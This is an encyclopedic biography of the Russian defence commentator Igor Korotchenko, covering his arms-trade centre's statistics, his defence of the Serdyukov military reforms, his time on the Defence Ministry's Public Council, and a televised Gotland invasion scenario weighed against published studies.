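# Igor Korotchenko, Russian officer, defence editor and television commentator

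## From military service to a defence magazine and an arms-trade centre, to 2010

Igor Yurievich Korotchenko, born in Riga on 15 February 1960, is a Russian defence journalist, television commentator and colonel in the reserve. He edits the magazine *Natsional'naya oborona* ("National Defence") and directs the Center for Analysis of World Arms Trade, a Moscow research centre known by its Russian initials, TsAMTO, or in some English-language reports as CAWAT. He has chaired the Russian Defence Ministry's Public Council, an advisory body of civilians and retired officers, and regularly appears on the political talk shows of Rossiya 1, a main state television channel.

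The magazine and the centre were both running by 2010, but Korotchenko's path from the air force to either one is harder to establish.

### Military service

The official statement about Korotchenko's military service comes from Britain, which put him on its sanctions list in April 2022. The Latvian data company Lursoft's copy of the entry, *Igor Yurievich KOROTCHENKO*, gives his birth date, birthplace and rank of reserve colonel. Lursoft also reproduces the British statement of reasons, which calls him "a former officer in Russia's Air Force". The statement does not name a military school, unit or speciality, give dates for his commission or discharge, or cite a Russian personnel file. British officials hardly needed such a file, since their case against him rested on his public statements about Ukraine.

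Korotchenko was born in 1960 in Riga, then the capital of Soviet Latvia, and was 31 when the Soviet Union dissolved. Any service before the end of 1991 was in the Soviet air force, so the phrase "Russia's Air Force" may not describe his whole service.

Accounts of his career also place him on the General Staff, the central planning and command body of the Russian armed forces. The British entry does not mention this posting, and his dates of service, department and job there are unconfirmed. Such a posting would not show that he held high command or worked in intelligence. The General Staff plans operations, runs mobilisation and includes the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate, but it also employs many middle-ranking officers who keep records, draft papers and handle technical questions for individual services.

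Korotchenko uses the rank of colonel, the highest below general. Russian law allows promotion up to colonel in the reserve, so he may have left active duty at a lower rank.

Fake Observers' *Igor Korotchenko*, a profile from a project that tracks politically biased election observers, reports that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, gave him a certificate for his contribution to "cooperation" with it. The SVR is a civilian agency, separate from the General Staff. The certificate shows that the agency valued something he did for it or with it, but not that he was ever on its staff. Its wording would suit a friendly journalist at least as well as a former officer.

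### The defence press

The Soviet state had helped officers to move into journalism around this time. Yulia Zheglova describes how in *Современная российская военная журналистика* ("Contemporary Russian Military Journalism"; Погорелый and Сафранчук, 2002), a collection of essays by journalists, analysts and former officials who had taken part in the change. The Soviet armed forces ran a huge press of their own, supervised by the army's political directorate, with 20 newspapers for the military districts and fleets, papers for most divisions, and the daily *Krasnaya zvezda* ("Red Star") as the model for them all. In April 1989 the Communist Party's leadership decided to place serving officers in civilian newsrooms because it thought the newly outspoken civilian press was damaging the army's standing. *Izvestiya* took two, *Sovetskaya Rossiya* three and the Novosti press agency five, all of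 whom stayed on the military's rolls while they worked as reporters. Zheglova regards the scheme as self-defence by the generals rather than a bid for political power.

Commercial military publications came next. The magazine *Voyennyi parad* ("Military Parade") advertised Russian weapons to foreign buyers, at first in English. *Nezavisimaya gazeta*, a commercial daily founded in December 1990, received so many articles from generals, military academics and defence-plant managers that it could not print them all, so it started a supplement, *Nezavisimoye voyennoye obozreniye* ("Independent Military Review"), which became a licensed weekly in 1997. Vadim Solovyov, who represents the weekly in the same collection, says its circulation grew from 4,000 copies to more than 30,000 in about five years. He also writes that Sergei Ivanov, then defence minister, forbade his subordinates to deal with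 it. Solovyov is praising his own paper, and the circulation figure is his own, but his essay gives a fair idea of the weekly's intended role as a civilian check on a ministry that disliked scrutiny.

A second weekly, *Voyenno-promyshlennyi kuryer* ("Military-Industrial Courier"), was closer to the arms makers. The masthead above a later article by the military commentator Konstantin Sivkov (Сивков) names an association of defence-industry companies and gives the date of the paper's first issue as 19 August 2003.

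Korotchenko's early newspaper career belongs somewhere in this setting, but it is unconfirmed whether he held a staff post at either weekly, and if so, which post and in which years. Solovyov's essay does not mention him, but this is weak evidence because it names hardly anyone who worked there. The only firm link dates from 2010. Russian Defense Policy's *Better Talk About Your Problems* (2015) heads an archive of that English-language blog's posts about Korotchenko. One of them, from 2010, notes that *Nezavisimoye voyennoye obozreniye* ran a shortened version of an article he had written for TsAMTO. This makes him a contributor in 2010, but does not show that he had a job there ten years earlier.

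The gap matters because the two papers would have given Korotchenko different training. At the first, he would have learned journalism at a paper in dispute with the Defence Ministry, but by 2010 he was among the more persistent public defenders of its minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, and of the Serdyukov reforms, the reorganisation of the armed forces begun in 2008.

### *Natsional'naya oborona*

The magazine Национальная оборона appears to date from 2006. The website that carries its article *Мы должны быть сильными!* ("We must be strong!", 2026) has a copyright line in the publishing house's name that runs from 2006 to 2026. This is the best indication of when the venture began, though it is weaker evidence than a registration certificate or a first issue.

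OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists and company data, reproduces a Russian tax service entry that lists Korotchenko as general director and sole owner of the limited company "Publishing House 'National Defense'". The entry gives no birth date, but the full name and the company both match. It also gives no starting dates, so it does not show who put up the money in 2006 or whether he has always been the sole owner. Korotchenko is therefore the editor-in-chief as well as the director and owner to whom an editor would normally answer, which is an unusual concentration of roles.

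The site's menu gives a fair picture of what the magazine covers:

- geopolitics, wars and the armies of other countries;
- the Russian armed forces, with separate headings for the navy, nuclear weapons, space and the intelligence services;
- the arms trade, military-technical cooperation and exhibitions;
- interviews, military history, books, anniversaries and obituaries.

Several headings in the magazine's news pages are the names of manufacturers: Almaz-Antey, which makes air-defence missiles; the United Aircraft Corporation and its fighter builder Sukhoi; the electronics firm Ratep; and Rostec, the state holding company that controls much of the defence industry. A standing heading gives a company at least a steady outlet for its announcements.

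It is unclear whether companies pay for their headings on the magazine's news page. The tax entry has no income figures, and a heading could belong to an advertiser or to a firm whose press releases the editors find useful. Paid coverage was an old concern in Russian military journalism. Погорелый and Сафранчук gave the last of their three chapters to the slide from public relations into *zakazukha*, slang for articles that an interested party has ordered and paid for. Their chapter is background about the trade, not evidence against this magazine. But a reader of *Natsional'naya oborona* on, say, the merits of a Sukhoi fighter should know that Sukhoi has a heading on the news page and that the magazine's finances are opaque.

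### TsAMTO and its way of counting

Russian Defense Policy called TsAMTO Korotchenko's "latest project" in 2010, though the centre had already issued a large database the year before. Its main products are a yearbook, a monthly magazine and a weekly news digest. The monthly dates from November 2009 and the yearbook runs to about 1,300 pages, according to *World Arms Trade Database*, a catalogue page from East View, an American company that sells access to the publications.

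The method is easiest to see in ЦАМТО's *База данных по мировому импорту вооружений и военной техники* (2009), a database of arms imports by more than 170 countries from 2001 to 2008. Each line lists a contract's buyer and seller, the type and number of weapons, the year of the order, the deliveries by year, and the price in dollars at the time of signing. One line records Azerbaijan's 2006 order of 14 used MiG-29 fighters from Ukraine for $140 million, with five arriving that year and nine the next. If the price is divided evenly among the aircraft, deliveries would be worth $50 million in 2006 and $90 million in 2007. According to the introduction, the data are for people who market military products abroad.

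The same database lists Algeria's purchase of five used MiG-29s from Ukraine, ordered in 1998 for $15 million, or $3 million each. The Azerbaijani aircraft cost $10 million each, but Ukraine had modernised them and the deal included 44 missiles. A total based on contract prices counts one of Azerbaijan's fighters as more than three of Algeria's, and part of that difference may reflect how well each buyer bargained.

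The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) runs the best-known database on the arms trade and tries to keep negotiated prices out of its figures. It measures the volume of arms transferred, using the number of weapons delivered in a given year and its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV). The result is not a sum of money, and SIPRI warns against comparing it with sales values. Financial values, according to SIPRI, have to come from governments and industry bodies, which define "arms" differently and may report licences in one country and customs data in another.

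TsAMTO's and SIPRI's figures for Russian arms exports look very different, but much of the difference comes from the units. TsAMTO's figure is in dollars, while SIPRI's is in TIV, which measures the volume of arms transferred rather than their price, so the two can't be compared directly. In March 2024, Defense Mirror's *Counter-trade, Undisclosed Deals May be Masking Russia's Arms Export Numbers* quoted TsAMTO's estimate of $13.75 billion a year. The article was published too early to include a full count for 2024, so 2023 is the most likely year to set beside it. SIPRI's figure for 2023, according to Trading Economics' *Weapons Sales*, was 1,329 million TIV.

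Trends are a fairer test, but Korotchenko disputes the collapse shown in SIPRI's data. SIPRI's series for Russia peaks at 8,786 million TIV in 2011 and falls by about 85% to its lowest point in 2023. SIPRI also found that Russian exports fell by 53% in 2019–2023 compared with the previous five years. Military Africa reported that Korotchenko objected to this finding because he considered SIPRI's information incomplete and unverified.

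The argument has some merit. Ruslan Pukhov, who runs a rival Moscow centre, made a milder version of it in TASS's *Key expert reveals why Western reports on arms exports from Russia, China*. He said the distortion was not deliberate, because SIPRI works only from open data and Russia had begun to classify much more of its own after American sanctions. SIPRI cannot count deliveries that outsiders cannot see. But the same secrecy stops outsiders from checking TsAMTO's total, so it cannot make that total more trustworthy. The total also matches the $13.75 billion that Defense News' *Russia claims 15 billion in 2025 arms exports with focus on Africa* (2026) gives as the Russian government's own claim for 2024. Western analysts, the article adds, put the real amount billions lower. Either the same sum was used for two different years or someone attached it to the wrong one. In both cases, TsAMTO's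 figure looks more like a repeat of the official number than an independent check of it.

The word "exports" can also mislead. *Russian arms exports*, from Pukhov's Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, separates four quantities that journalists tend to mix up: the value of weapons delivered in a year, the money received, the value of new contracts and the total of orders still on the books. The headline figure is usually the value of deliveries. A claim about Russian arms exports is hard to test unless it specifies which of the four it refers to.

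TsAMTO defines its world totals more clearly. Yuz.uz's *Arms sales have become a record after the Cold War, CAWAT said* (2025) reports its total of $111.6 billion for 2024, in current dollars. That total uses the categories of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which covers major weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. The 2009 database also includes radars, flight simulators and 500 pairs of night-vision devices for Algeria, so the sum of its entries is not comparable with the later totals. Current dollars are also not adjusted for inflation, which makes any record set in a later year look larger than it is in real terms.

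### The 2010 aircraft forecast

The article that *Nezavisimoye voyennoye obozreniye* picked up in 2010 is a good example of Korotchenko's work at this stage because its figures could later be checked. It discussed the state armament programme for 2011 to 2020, Russia's ten-year plan for buying weapons. The government carries out such a programme through yearly contracts, known as the state defence order. Korotchenko worked from a budget of 22 trillion roubles, about 19 trillion of it for the armed forces themselves, and expected the money to buy 500 aircraft, 1,000 helicopters and 200 air-defence systems. He conceded that it would not cover everything the services needed after twenty years of very small purchases.

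For aircraft he went type by type, drawing on what officials had already announced. Russian Defense Policy preserved the list:

| Aircraft | Role | Core number | Possible extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An-124 | heavy transport | 20 | – |
| An-70 | medium transport | 50 | – |
| Il-476 | heavy transport | 50 | – |
| Il-112B | light transport | no figure | – |
| Su-35S | fighter | 48 | – |
| Su-27SM | fighter | 12 | – |
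| Su-30MK2 | fighter | 4 | – |
| PAK FA | new-generation fighter | 60 | – |
| Su-34 | strike aircraft | 32 | 60–80 |
| Su-25UBM / Su-25TM | ground attack | 10 | 20 |
| MiG-35 | fighter | 30 | – |
| MiG-29SMT / MiG-29UB | fighter and trainer | 20–30 | – |
| MiG-29K / MiG-29KUB | carrier fighter | 26 | 22 |
| Yak-130 | trainer | 120 | – |
| New early-warning type | airborne radar | 2–3 | – |
| Be-200PS | amphibious rescue | 8–10 | – |
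| **Sum** | | **492–505** | **102–122** |

Korotchenko gave his total as about 500 to 600. The core numbers add up to between 492 and 505, or 594 to 627 with every optional batch included. His total is therefore roughly right, though the highest figure exceeds his by 27 and leaves out an unknown number of Il-112Bs. The core aircraft include 120 transports and 120 Yak-130 trainers, so nearly half would not have been front-line combat aircraft. Korotchenko stressed transports because, he argued, an army of a million men had to be able to move between distant parts of the country.

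The forecast also agreed with the air force's own. Later in 2010 Lieutenant General Igor Sadofyev, its chief of aviation, promised 1,500 new aircraft by 2020, the sum of Korotchenko's 500 aeroplanes and 1,000 helicopters. The blog said his numbers looked "pretty on-target" in that light. But he had built them from public announcements, so the match shows that he reported the plan accurately, not that the plan would work.

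Deliveries fell short of several of the most ambitious items on the list. Russia received none of the 50 An-70s, a joint project with Ukraine that ended after the two countries broke with each other in 2014. It also built no new An-124s. The list included 60 PAK FAs, but the air force received its first production aircraft, by then renamed the Su-57, only in December 2020. These three types accounted for 130 aircraft, more than a quarter of the core total, and only one had been delivered by the end of 2020. However, the air force received its 48 Su-35S fighters and then roughly as many again under a second contract. Because some deliveries exceeded the list, the shortfalls alone cannot show how far out the overall figure was.

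They do show where the method was weak. Korotchenko treated a type still in flight testing the same as one with a signed contract and a working production line. Russian Defense Policy complained at the time that he said little about whether Russia could pay for all this or whether its factories could build it.

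## The Defence Ministry's Public Council and the Serdyukov reforms, 2010 to 2013

In 2010 Korotchenko defended the Serdyukov reforms as a journalist. By about the start of 2011 he was also a member of the Defence Ministry's Public Council, which he later chaired. Newspapers identified him by his ministry title, though the post gave him no authority over the ministry.

### A council without powers

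Sergei Ivanov, then defence minister, signed the order creating the council on 16 November 2006. He credited the idea to the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov and described the council as a consultative body for discussing the armed forces' most urgent problems, according to Interfax's *Defense minister orders Public Council to be established*. He also expected it to raise public trust in the military.

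The legal basis was presidential decree No. 842, which Vladimir Putin signed that August. It allows a minister to set up a council when the Civic Chamber, a national advisory assembly, proposes one. Members serve unpaid and the ministry handles the organisation. The decree does not entitle a council to block a contract, see secret papers or make the minister answer it. Putin amended the decree in May 2013 so that ministries had to choose members jointly with the Civic Chamber, but by then Korotchenko was no longer chairman.

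The Defence Ministry wrote the first council's rules and membership list itself, as the Russian press-monitoring agency WPS noted after the opening meeting in January 2007. WPS's *Permanent attempts at civil control* reported that critics thought at most a third of the 51 members could do any regular oversight. Almost half were business people and media executives with little connection to the army. Valentina Melnikova, who led a union of soldiers' mothers and often opposed the ministry, joined anyway and called the council a step forward, but recalled that the ministry had tried something similar in 2001.

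The council's members elect its chairman, but the ministry puts forward a candidate. TASS reported that the newspaper editor Pavel Gusev became chairman on 24 April 2013 after the ministry nominated him and the members approved. Gusev promised a council "capable of providing all the assistance the Defence Ministry may need", although a watchdog is supposed to scrutinise the ministry.

The ministry gave the council's first chairman, the film director Nikita Mikhalkov, a flashing blue light that let his car ignore some traffic rules. Prosecutors ruled that he was not entitled to it because he was not an official, according to The Moscow Times' *No Light for Mikhalkov* (2010). He resigned in May 2011 with an open letter that mocked that month's Victory Day parade. One of his stated reasons was that he could not influence what happened in the army. Two other Moscow Times articles differ on when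 he lost the light. *In the Spotlight* (2011) puts the letter shortly after the ministry took the light away, whereas *Mikhalkov Loses His Flashing Blue Light* (2011) reports that he lost it after he quit.

### When Korotchenko was chairman

The date Korotchenko joined the council is unconfirmed. Russian Defense Policy mentions him as a member in an undated post written more than six months after a mid-2010 reorganisation, so he had joined by roughly the start of 2011.

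Korotchenko became chairman after Mikhalkov left, though probably not immediately. On 8 August 2011 the post was still vacant and the former Olympic gymnast Aleksey Nemov was the favourite to fill it, according to Russian Defense Policy's *Possible Mikhalkov Replacement* (2011). Melnikova said that the ministry had proposed Nemov, but that the council was also considering other candidates and would decide in September. Whether Nemov ever took the post is unconfirmed.

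Fifteen months later, Korotchenko was chairman. Alexander Bratersky (2012) called him head of the ministry's public advisory council in *Amid Defense Ministry Shakeup, Corruption Case Grows* on 7 November 2012, and Natalya Krainova (2012) did the same in *Gerasimov New Head of General Staff* three days later. Both articles come from the same newsroom, The Moscow Times. His chairmanship ended no later than Gusev's election the following April, so it lasted at most about twenty months, and the direct evidence covers only a few days of that period.

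Lursoft's copy of the British sanctions entry of April 2022 lists him as chairman of the Public Council, nine years after Gusev replaced him. A second term would explain the title, but there is no other evidence of one. Officials most likely copied the title from an old biography. The British statement of reasons does not mention the post, so they had little reason to check whether the title was current. The evidence supports calling him a former chairman who was in office in November 2012 and had left by 24 April 2013.

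### Brigades and joint commands

The army that Serdyukov inherited in 2007 still had the structure of a much larger one. Soviet planners expected a long war and counted on millions of reservists, so only about 50 of the 200 Soviet ground divisions were fully manned. The others consisted mostly of officers and stored equipment, and some needed a month to reach full strength. In 2008 Russia still had units with 500 officers and a single company of 100 soldiers.

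Vitaly Shlykov, a former military intelligence officer who headed one of the Public Council's commissions, described the reforms in *The Secrets of Serdyukov's Blitzkrieg*. He had argued since 1990 that only a civilian minister could reform the army, and he was delighted with the results. By his account, Serdyukov announced in October 2008 that he would cut the officer corps from 355,000 to 150,000 and ground-force units from 1,980 to 172. Brigades, smaller than divisions and permanently at full strength, would replace the half-empty formations. By December 2009, Shlykov wrote, the ministry had formed 85 brigades and reported that they were at least 95% staffed.

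The reforms next gave four joint strategic commands, each responsible for a region, wartime control of the forces there, including most of the aircraft that had belonged to the air force's own chain of command. When rumours spread that the air force's commander, Aleksandr Zelin, would retire, Korotchenko said the heads of the separate services now mattered less because practically all aviation except the strategic bombers would answer to the regional commanders. He considered this normal modern practice, in the West as well.

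Korotchenko also overstated the condition of the new brigades when he described them as fully manned and equipped. Even Shlykov distinguished readiness, meaning how close a unit is to its wartime strength, from fighting capability, and put the share of modern equipment at only 10%. In 2012 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported that shortages of trained sergeants and capable soldiers had seriously weakened the brigades. The military analyst Pavel Felgengauer pointed out that conscripts served for one year and arrived in two intakes a year, so at any time half of them had served less than six months. A blogger who discussed his article, in a post collected under Russian Defense Policy's *Gerasimov Says No Sharp Course Change*, agreed that the brigades were short of men but would not call the whole reform a failure.

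### Who should hold the money

Korotchenko defended Serdyukov mainly by pointing to his changes to arms purchasing. Generals had both decided which weapons the forces needed and arranged the contracts, so a manufacturer could bribe one person to influence both. Serdyukov, who had previously run the tax service, wanted to separate the two jobs. He set up a department to examine prices, and in mid-2010 his ministry also took over Rosoboronpostavka, an agency meant to negotiate arms contracts and accept deliveries. Korotchenko told the magazine *Profil* in late 2010 that under the new system generals would state their requirements and civilians would allocate the money. He expected moving generals away from "the feeding trough" to take until 2012. The Public Council issued a similar statement.

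The agency was slow to start. By early 2011 it had filled only 152 of its 980 posts, though its average pay of 135,000 roubles a month was the highest of any federal body. Korotchenko said other ministries with armed forces were sabotaging the agency to keep their contracts, and he thought it was too early to judge it. He also said that even very highly paid officials would be tempted to skim billion-rouble contracts. This is a problem for his own case, because civilians who took over the money from generals would face the same temptation and still need oversight.

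Korotchenko also claimed that Serdyukov's enemies opposed him because he had cut off their illegal income. He gave the example of the head of a large defence company who, he said, had stolen billions of roubles a year and began paying for a campaign to discredit the minister once Serdyukov stopped him. He named neither the man nor the company. Such people very probably existed, but the theory doesn't account for all the opposition. Serdyukov planned to remove more than 200,000 officers, most of whom had never dealt with arms contracts and had good reason to be angry about losing their careers. The Communists in parliament had demanded his resignation in September 2008, a month before he announced the cuts, saying the army was 40,000 officers short.

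### Was half the defence order stolen?

Korotchenko told *Profil* that in recent years thieves had taken 40 to 50% of the state defence order. A few months later, in the newspaper *Novyye izvestiya*, he put the share at 45 to 50% at least. He supplied no audit, method or list of contracts for either figure.

*Profil* also reported in the same article that military prosecutors had told a closed session of a parliamentary committee that corruption in the Defence Ministry cost 2.2 billion roubles in the first ten months of 2010. That is far too little to be 40 to 50% of the 2010 order, even without knowing the order's exact size. If it were, the whole order would have been worth 4.4 to 5.5 billion roubles. At 118 million roubles each, the price that the ground forces' commander quoted for a T-90 tank in 2011, that would have bought between 37 and 47 tanks and nothing else. The new armament programme,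 which began in 2011, averaged 1.9 trillion roubles a year for the armed forces. Half of that would be 950 billion roubles, more than 400 times the prosecutors' figure.

This does not refute Korotchenko, because the prosecutors were counting something else:

| | Korotchenko's estimate | Prosecutors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Period | "recent years" | January to October 2010 |
| Spending covered | state defence order | Defence Ministry, including building and property |
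| What counts as a loss | theft, work without results, weapons that missed their specification | losses in corruption cases |
| Amount | 40–50% of the order | 2.2 billion roubles |

The prosecutors' total of 2.2 billion leaves out inflated prices that nobody investigated. Some of it also came from building work and property deals, so it is not a safe minimum for theft from the defence order.

Korotchenko's definition has the opposite fault, because it included money spent on work that produced no real result and on weapons that failed to meet their technical requirements. Some of those failures surely involved fraud, but others occurred because engineers were attempting something difficult with worn-out machinery. Rosbalt, a news agency, reported that Russia's Audit Chamber found only half of the 2009 defence order completed. (Rosbalt's director was married to the dismissed former head of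 Rosoboronpostavka, so it was hardly neutral.) Counting unfinished work as stolen money could produce a figure close to Korotchenko's. He may have reached his figure that way, though he did not say so.

He also cited India, which he said got 100 tanks for the money that bought Russia 14. Theft and small orders could each explain part of such a gap. The defence analyst Mikhail Barabanov attributed the T-90's high price to its short production run. Viktor Baranets, a military journalist, said the price had doubled in two years because metal and electricity cost more and the tank now had expensive foreign thermal sights.

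Korotchenko's charge that officials stole a great deal was well supported, but his percentage was a guess. The army already had a reputation as one of Russia's most corrupt institutions before Serdyukov arrived, according to PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Military under Sergei Shoigu*. The non-governmental National Anticorruption Committee put the usual kickback on defence contracts at 60 to 70%, twice the civilian rate. But the state kept arms prices secret, as the blogger at Russian Defense Policy observed, so nobody outside could work out what the kickbacks cost.

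The prosecutors' report also did not show that Serdyukov was winning. Prosecutors called the effort against corruption in the forces "insufficiently effective" and counted 311 corruption crimes in the North Caucasus military district, up from 184 in the same months of 2009. Ruslan Pukhov, the head of the rival research centre, saw two possible reasons, both consistent with the case numbers: officials who expected dismissal might be grabbing what they could, or prosecutors might be working harder.

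### "The trend is important"

In 2011 Andrey Shariy of Radio Svoboda asked Korotchenko to defend the reforms after two ammunition depots had exploded, investigators had arrested the head of the military medical service, and an officer had claimed in a video that soldiers were being fed dog food.

Korotchenko conceded the point about the explosions, saying that the system for storing and dismantling munitions could not withstand criticism. He said the dog food was the Interior Ministry's problem, since the soldiers belonged to its troops, and that the arrest proved the Defence Ministry no longer had any "untouchables". He concluded, in the translation by Russian Defense Policy, "Of course, there are many problems with military reform, but the trend is important."

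The blogger called Korotchenko articulate and dogged but complained that he usually relied on his own assertions and offered few facts or examples, while acknowledging that the interview was short. Korotchenko had made his remark about the trend before this criticism. The blogger argued that an arrest is good news only if arrests are reducing crime, and saw no sign of that yet. Korotchenko had also said that a corrupt country would naturally have corruption in its army. The blogger considered this an old excuse of Sergei Ivanov's that the armed forces of many other countries had already disproved.

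The criticism is fair, especially of the word "trend". Showing a trend requires at least two measurements, and Korotchenko had some available. The ministry had published its units' staffing before and after the change, and Shlykov had based a whole article on those numbers. On corruption, where Korotchenko made his boldest claims, the only figures available over time were the prosecutors', and they were rising. He also gave a target of nearly 70% new weapons within ten years, but a target is not evidence of a trend.

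### The Mistral and the limits on buying abroad

Serdyukov's readiness to buy foreign weapons angered Russian manufacturers. The largest purchase was the Mistral, a French warship that carries helicopters and landing craft. In 2010 Korotchenko argued for buying it at a round table organised by Pukhov's centre. He said the ship would be extremely useful to the navy, but his main argument was political. He said the purchase was part of a wider bargain between Moscow and Paris, which made France certain to win the coming tender. He also seemed to value the ship as a sign of France's independence from the United States.

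Viktor Litovkin, who covered the meeting for *Nezavisimoye voyennoye obozreniye*, asked what the ship was for. He said Russia's military doctrine did not call for the navy to carry out overseas landings, and a lightly armed Mistral would need escorts that Russia was not building in sufficient numbers. Another speaker, Aleksey Bezborodov, doubted that Russian shipyards could build the third and fourth ships, which the plan assigned to them. The journalist Ilya Kramnik made a better case for the ship than Korotchenko did, arguing that a ship lasts for decades and the navy's tasks could change in that time.

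Korotchenko was right about the deal. France's president announced it on 24 December 2010, and the two governments signed an agreement a month later, TASS reported. The contract for two ships followed in June 2011, according to Barents Observer's *Russian defense officials criticizing Mistral contract*. He was wrong about French independence, at least in the sense that Russia could not rely on it. France cancelled the sale in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, without delivering either ship.

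In 2011 the ground forces' commander, General Postnikov, publicly complained that Russian armour was poor and overpriced. Korotchenko agreed on Vesti FM radio that some of the weapons planned for the army were obsolete and that its vehicles did not protect their crews well enough. But he said Russia could not become dependent on the West. It could buy some Western technology, and licences for thermal sights and modern ammunition, while its own industry went on producing the major weapons. Buying a complete French warship is hard to reconcile with that position, unless the plan to build later ships in Russia made the purchase a kind of licence.

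Serdyukov's successors were stricter about buying foreign equipment. In January 2013 Ivan Kharchenko, a senior defence-industry official, said Russia would stop buying ready-made Western equipment (Bratersky 2013). The purchase of the two French ships would go ahead because Russia had already spent too much on them to stop.

### After Serdyukov's fall

Putin dismissed Serdyukov on 6 November 2012 and appointed Sergei Shoigu in his place (Natalya Krainova, *Putin Fires Defense Minister Amid Scandal*, 2012). Investigators suspected officials at the ministry and at Oboronservis, a holding company the ministry controlled, of selling military property cheaply to associates. The Jamestown Foundation put the alleged loss at more than three billion roubles.

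The scandal was awkward for Korotchenko's argument about civilians and money. Serdyukov had raised the civilian share of the ministry's staff from 13 to 46%, and investigators were now accusing some of the senior civilians he had promoted. The case showed that taking control of money away from generals did not guarantee honesty, but it concerned land and buildings, so it did not show that civilian control of arms contracts had failed.

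Korotchenko adjusted quickly, telling Bratersky on 7 November that Shoigu made balanced decisions and would not rush to replace senior officers. Two days later Shoigu replaced the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Makarov, with Valery Gerasimov. Korotchenko then told Krainova that Shoigu would choose people based on their professionalism and how comfortable he was working with them. Alexander Golts, an independent military analyst, thought the choice was entirely about loyalty.

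Gerasimov soon assured foreign military attachés that the reforms would continue with corrections. Korotchenko agreed. He had defended Serdyukov for two years, but he now said, in the translation by Russian Defense Policy, "We didn't have Anatoliy Serdyukov's reform", and that the president had set its main parameters. He expected changes only in military education, medicine and the supervision of outsourced services. Aleksandr Khramchikhin, a more sceptical analyst, replied that there was no course to correct, because Serdyukov had worked by trial and error.

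Korotchenko had a point about formal responsibility. Dmitry Medvedev was president when the reforms began in 2008 and had approved the reduction in military colleges before Serdyukov announced it. But in 2010 Korotchenko had told *Profil* that Serdyukov himself was breaking up the corrupt networks and that the thieves wanted to remove him.

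## Television commentary, the Caspian institute and sanctions, 2013 to 2026

In June 2015, two years after Gusev replaced Korotchenko as chairman of the Public Council, the BBC's Russian Service asked him and three other commentators at Army-2015, a large state arms show, which military weaknesses Russia needed to fix at once. According to a summary by Russian Defense Policy (2015), Korotchenko said Russia was short of every kind of drone, from small tactical aircraft to strategic ones, including drones that could strike targets. He also complained that new defence ministers changed priorities and made arbitrary decisions, especially about buying weapons.

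He was right about drones. Seven years later, in autumn 2022, Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones bought from Iran.

To curb arbitrary decisions by ministers, Korotchenko proposed making their deputies and the commanders of the services permanent. The blogger at Russian Defense Policy replied that the Soviet Union had come close to doing this, and that the result was arbitrariness and stagnation. The proposal also fits badly with what Korotchenko had said in 2011, when he played down the service commanders and backed Serdyukov, a minister who had overturned almost everything he inherited. That year he blamed the failure of the two previous armament programmes on corruption in the ministry and the defence industry, but by 2015 he was stressing ministers who changed their minds. The two explanations could both be true, though only the first was consistent with his defence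 of Serdyukov.

### On state television and radio

Korotchenko appears on state television as an invited expert. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, describes him as a regular guest of Vladimir Solovyov, one of Russia's best-known pro-government presenters, on Rossiya 1 and the state radio station Vesti FM. The foundation's note, which OpenSanctions reproduces, doesn't give a starting date. He was already commenting on Vesti FM in 2011, but the date he became a regular on Rossiya 1 is unconfirmed.

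In 2011 he had also told Radio Svoboda that the army had stopped preparing for "mythical wars with NATO" and now concentrated on smaller, irregular conflicts, but ten years later he was describing a war with NATO on television.

### The Gotland scenario

The broadcast became known abroad in March 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the Ukrainian government adviser Anton Gerashchenko posted a clip of it. According to the British tabloid *The Sun*, whose account the NZ Herald relayed, it originally aired on Rossiya 1 at the end of 2021. The programme and exact date are unconfirmed. What came before the clip is also unconfirmed, and a presenter's question, for example, might show how seriously Korotchenko meant what he said.

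His scenario went as follows:

1. Russia jams NATO's radars.
2. Russian transport aircraft land on Gotland, a Swedish island in the middle of the Baltic Sea, with S-400 air-defence missiles and Bastion anti-ship missiles. At this point, he said, "no-one knows or sees anything".
3. Troops advance from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, towards the Suwalki corridor. This is the strip along the Polish-Lithuanian border through which NATO would have to send reinforcements by land.
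4. Russia declares a no-fly zone of 400 km and threatens targets across the whole Baltic Sea.
5. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania pledge allegiance to Moscow. Sweden accepts permanent neutrality and leases Gotland to Russia for 99 years.

Korotchenko was a reserve officer with no command, and he was presenting a scenario, not announcing a plan. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), a government body, had already raised the central idea in March 2019, when it warned that Russia might seize Gotland in a crisis and put air-defence missiles there to seal off the Baltic states.

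Suzanne Freeman, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined whether Russia could do it in *Are Current Russian Expeditionary Capabilities Capable of a Coup de Main*, a 2021 study for the American research institute CSIS. She used the rule of thumb that an attacker needs 1.5 to 2 soldiers for each defender, and took two as the safe figure. Sweden had about 850 troops on the island, with 350 in a mechanised unit with tanks and 500 in the Home Guard. Russia had two battalion tactical groups of naval infantry ready in Kaliningrad, totalling 1,400 to 1,800 soldiers, which is roughly enough.

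The difficulty is getting them there before 1,200 Swedish marines arrive from the mainland. With the marines, Sweden would have 2,050 soldiers on Gotland and would outnumber the attackers. Freeman's estimates of the race are these:

| Force | Transport | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one Russian battalion group from Kaliningrad | four landing ships | 11 hours | coastal missiles and submarines |
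| Two Russian battalion groups from Kaliningrad | helicopters, in more than four trips | nearly 10 hours of flying | loading and refuelling take extra time |
| Four Russian airborne battalion groups from near Moscow | heavy transport aircraft | 4.5 days | a wider operation is harder to hide |
| 1,200 Swedish marines | 35 fast boats, in two trips | about 9 hours | they need warning and high readiness |

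Freeman concluded that Russia could take the island, but it would be logistically difficult. The airborne troops gave Russia the best chance, since Sweden's partners would need about a week to assemble a sizeable force, according to a 2021 estimate by FOI.

Jamming is the strongest part of Korotchenko's scenario. Freeman assumed that Sweden might first detect the helicopters on a radar with a range of 470 km. If Russia jammed that radar, the marines would set out later and could lose the race, which they otherwise win by only an hour or so. But if the radars all failed at once, that would itself be a warning, and the Swedish soldiers on Gotland would notice a Russian transport aircraft landing on their runway even without radar.

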